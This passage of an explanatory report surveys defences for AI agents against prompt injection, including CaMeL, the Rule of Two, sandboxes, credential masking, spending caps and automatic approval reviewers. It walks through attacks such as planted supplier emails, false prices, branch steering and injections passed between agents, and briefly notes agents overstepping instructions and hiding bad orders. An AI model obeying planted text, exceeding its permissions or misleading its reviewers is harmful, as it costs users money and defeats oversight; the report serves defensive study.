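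Spotlighting, which marks the text as data, lowered the average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%, while the sandwich defence lowered it to 10.4%. With the GLM-5 model, spotlighting raised the rate at which the agent accepted a false reading of a figure from 7.1% to 18.6%. Perhaps labelling a passage as data makes a model more likely to use it as evidence, which is what this attacker wants.

Limiting which tools the agent may use made little difference either. Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against a policy, still let 15.4% of attacks succeed, because the agent needs the refund tool to do its job and only the refund amount is wrong.

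The benchmark could overstate or understate the live risk. The agent always reads the planted text during a task that the text fits, which a real attacker can't guarantee. But the user in the benchmark also tells the agent which source to trust, while a shop owner who writes "sort out this complaint" does not. The attacks weren't optimised against the agents, and none of the five models is among the newest.

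Zhang and colleagues suggest that a filter should check whether a source has the authority to settle the question, as well as whether its text reads like a command. They also suggest that the harness accept each important value only from a source with authority over it. In the refund case, the amount would have to come from the order record, regardless of what the buyer wrote.

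## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters don't stop every injection. An operator can plan for the ones that succeed by using ordinary software to limit what the agent can read, send or spend. The strictest designs also keep strangers' text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading design of this kind. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If the hardware shop's owner asked for everything below its minimum to be restocked at the supplier's current price, CaMeL would work like this:

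1. A planning model sees only the owner's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the stock table, picks the items below their minimum, gets the supplier's latest email, finds each item's price in it and orders the shortfall.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email.
3. To get a price, the interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns a number.
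4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The quantity comes from the shop's stock table and the price from an outside email.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or refuses the call.

The paragraph about 400 tins of stain reaches only the second model, which can't place orders. The program orders only items that the stock table shows are running low, so the email can't add anything to the order, just as it couldn't with a conventional restocking program.

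The email can still supply a false price. CaMeL's policies exist for this kind of attack, and Nikolaou and colleagues give a strict example:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point of every possible run", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. The rule stops an email from determining who gets paid or how much. It also stops the agent from paying any invoice that arrives by email, because the amount comes from the email.

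CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs. CaMeLoT also checks the whole program before it starts, so that a policy doesn't stop the agent partway through a task. If the check finds a path that breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) proposes a competing defence and reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual agent loop, completed 59 and let few attacks through.

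CaMeL's policies seem to cause most of its loss in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies on and off. With them on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs. Turning them off roughly doubled the number of completed runs but let a few attacks succeed.

Separating planning from reading provides much of the protection by itself. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain. But the planner can still write a program that removes this protection. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tool was called.

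CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only in runs where the change happens. In other runs, the unchanged variable reveals that the condition was false, but CaMeL leaves it unmarked. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter that closes such gaps and proved its guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent can also declare an untrusted value acceptable, which let it complete about as many tasks as CaMeL does when run without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

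In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill was in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Recording where data came from cannot distinguish a true bill from a false one in the same file. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's own evaluation included a successful attack of this kind, which its designers had placed outside the threat model.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial tasks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

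### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three CaMeL agents to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a coworker on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent did not follow the request, but it pasted the summary, which included the request, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planner added the email to its plan. Bankrbot similarly treated Grok's reply as an order.

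Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains outside data. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no protection to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, so these fixed attacks can't show how much either defense helps the newest models.

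Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the plan has to account for what might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with many fallback branches. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

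It was also still vulnerable to *branch steering*, in which a false observation leads the program down a branch it already contains. Most of the programs included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement made to look like one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Checks that compared the screenshot with the page's code, or asked a second model, didn't reliably stop this.

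### The Rule of Two applied to two agents

The *Agents Rule of Two* limits an unsupervised agent to two of three risky properties and requires much less engineering. If an agent needs all three, Meta advises having a person approve its actions or checking them in another reliable way.

The shop's agent, which reads supplier emails and places orders, has all three. The owner could remove any one of them:

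- **Untrustworthy input.** Meta suggests accepting email only from trusted senders. That wouldn't have stopped the stain order, which came from the real supplier's mailbox.
- **Sensitive access.** Without the ordering account, the agent can compare prices but can't restock anything.
- **Power to act.** The agent can draft orders for the owner to confirm, which costs the owner time and works only if the owner reads them.

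The rule applies to each session, so the owner could also split the job. One session would read the emails and fill in a table of prices, and a new session that had never seen the emails would place the orders. The table should accept only numbers for known products, which would keep out the planted paragraph but not a false price.

An agent that reviews public repositories on a machine that holds keys has the first two properties, so it shouldn't change anything or communicate. But it has to post its review, and Guan's attacks on GitHub agents showed that a comment is enough to leak a stolen key. It is better to remove the keys. The harness can keep the AI model's key on a separate machine and let the agent post comments when it has no secrets to leak. This barely affects reading and commenting, but the agent can no longer run tests that need a password or publish a release.

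A planted instruction could still make this reviewer overlook a flaw, because the rule doesn't cover misleading answers.

### Sandboxes and address lists

On a developer's computer, a sandbox can enforce similar limits. Anthropic distinguishes file isolation, which stops a hijacked agent from changing system files, from network isolation, which stops it from sending data out. The sandbox needs both, because without network isolation the agent could send out any key it can read, and without file isolation it could alter another program that has network access.

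The two leading coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, have different sandbox defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and lets them write only to the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Once the developer turns it on, the list of allowed network addresses starts empty and commands can write to the project folder. They can still read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the developer lists the files to protect. Codex can also make chosen files unreadable.

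In the earlier example of a planted README, the shop's payment key would not have leaked if the agent had been blocked from either reading the settings file or using the network.

Both limits have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools and connectors to outside services run outside the sandbox under separate rules. The sandbox's network filter checks the site's name but normally not the encrypted contents, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. Rehberger's upload to an attacker's Anthropic account exploited the same kind of gap.

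These restrictions make agents less convenient to use. With the network off, the agent can't install a package until someone approves the connection. Docker, most database drivers and some other common tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so developers exempt them, and exempted commands run with the developer's full access. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which removes many of the interruptions.

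### Credentials that are worth little to a thief

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly and permits little. The unauthorised Cline release came about two weeks after the signs of tampering in the nightly workflow. If the attacker took the npm token at that time, a token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired well before the release. A short lifetime doesn't help against an attacker who uses the token immediately, but a token valid only for nightly versions couldn't have published a main release.

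Codex's cloud version goes further and removes the developer's secrets before the agent starts. It first installs software with access to both the network and the secrets. The agent then works without the secrets and, by default, without network access.

Claude Code can instead *mask* a credential. Commands receive a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in requests to approved sites. If a hijacked agent leaks the placeholder, it exposes nothing of value, but it can still misuse the credential on the approved site, for example by posting to the developer's GitHub account. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Masking also relies on a setting that Anthropic still calls experimental.

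### Limits on prices and payments

A shop can't take away its agent's power to set prices and spend money, but it can limit the amounts. A few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the shop's accounts can enforce these limits.

Screws cost the hardware shop $4.10 a box and sell for $6.50. The false email asks for 400 tins of stain, at an invented price of $15 each, or $6,000 in all. The owner could set these limits:

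| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floor 20% above cost, or $4.92 a box | Matching a fake rival at $3.60 | A fake rival at $4.92, which cuts the margin from $2.40 to $0.82 | The shop can't match a real rival at $4.80 or clear old stock |
| Spending cap of $300 an order and $800 a week | The $6,000 stain order | Smaller stain orders, up to $800 a week | The owner has to approve large seasonal orders |
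| Approved payees only | A transfer to a stranger's wallet, or the $3 licence scam | Unwanted goods from a real supplier | New suppliers have to wait for the owner |
| A day's delay before each order goes out | Any bad order the owner spots in time | Orders nobody checks | Every delivery arrives a day later |

The weekly cap matters because an attacker could split the stain purchase into 20 orders of $300. A limit on quantity would add protection with little effort. If the shop never stores more than 40 boxes of screws and has 12, the code can refuse any order above 28, even if a supplier's page lists a higher minimum.

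These limits work only if their inputs come from the shop's own records. If the agent takes the cost of screws from an email, a false cost changes the price floor. If it takes a supplier's bank details from an invoice, it can pay a stranger under an approved name.

A delay or a right to cancel helps only if someone notices the problem, and a hijacked agent may hide it. The owner should therefore get a list of pending orders directly from the ordering system rather than a summary from the agent. Cryptocurrency payments and data leaks can't be undone, so they need limits that apply before the agent acts.

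### Whether people read what they approve

Many of these measures rely on a person to approve exceptions. LivePI counted an attack as stopped by its two-layer defence once it reached a person for approval. But Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

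An experiment in the 2026 post is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most commands are safe to approve. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that frequent prompts wear people down. However, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces these prompts.

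Permission prompts also lead some people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of that difference may arise because users also reject plans for being poor work. Still, it seems sensible to ask the shop's owner to approve one weekly order list instead of forty separate tool calls.

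Even careful reading isn't enough if the prompt itself repeats an attacker's false facts, as in the forged-data attacks.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code and Codex can now send these decisions to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Text planted in a tool result therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't pass on a false justification.

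Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, auto mode's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who checks every action carefully.

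For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned a test from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each:

| Agent | No approval step | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

No attacks succeeded against the Claude models with the reviewer on, but almost none had succeeded without it, so this result is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. The Codex result is more informative, because automatic approval and the sandbox that comes with it stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that had worked without them. Neither agent used its maker's own browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

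Codex's version, Auto-review, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the refused cases, so a person had to decide on three actions instead of 720.

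In synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 99.3% of injected actions that ran external code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The rate was 90.2% when the tests also included deleting and tampering with data, though OpenAI considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. Human and automated testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

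A reviewer like Claude Code's would see the owner's request to restock whatever is running low and the order for 400 tins of stain, but not the stock table, so it couldn't check whether the shop was short of stain. The ordering code can check this when it applies its quantity limit, because it reads the stock table directly.
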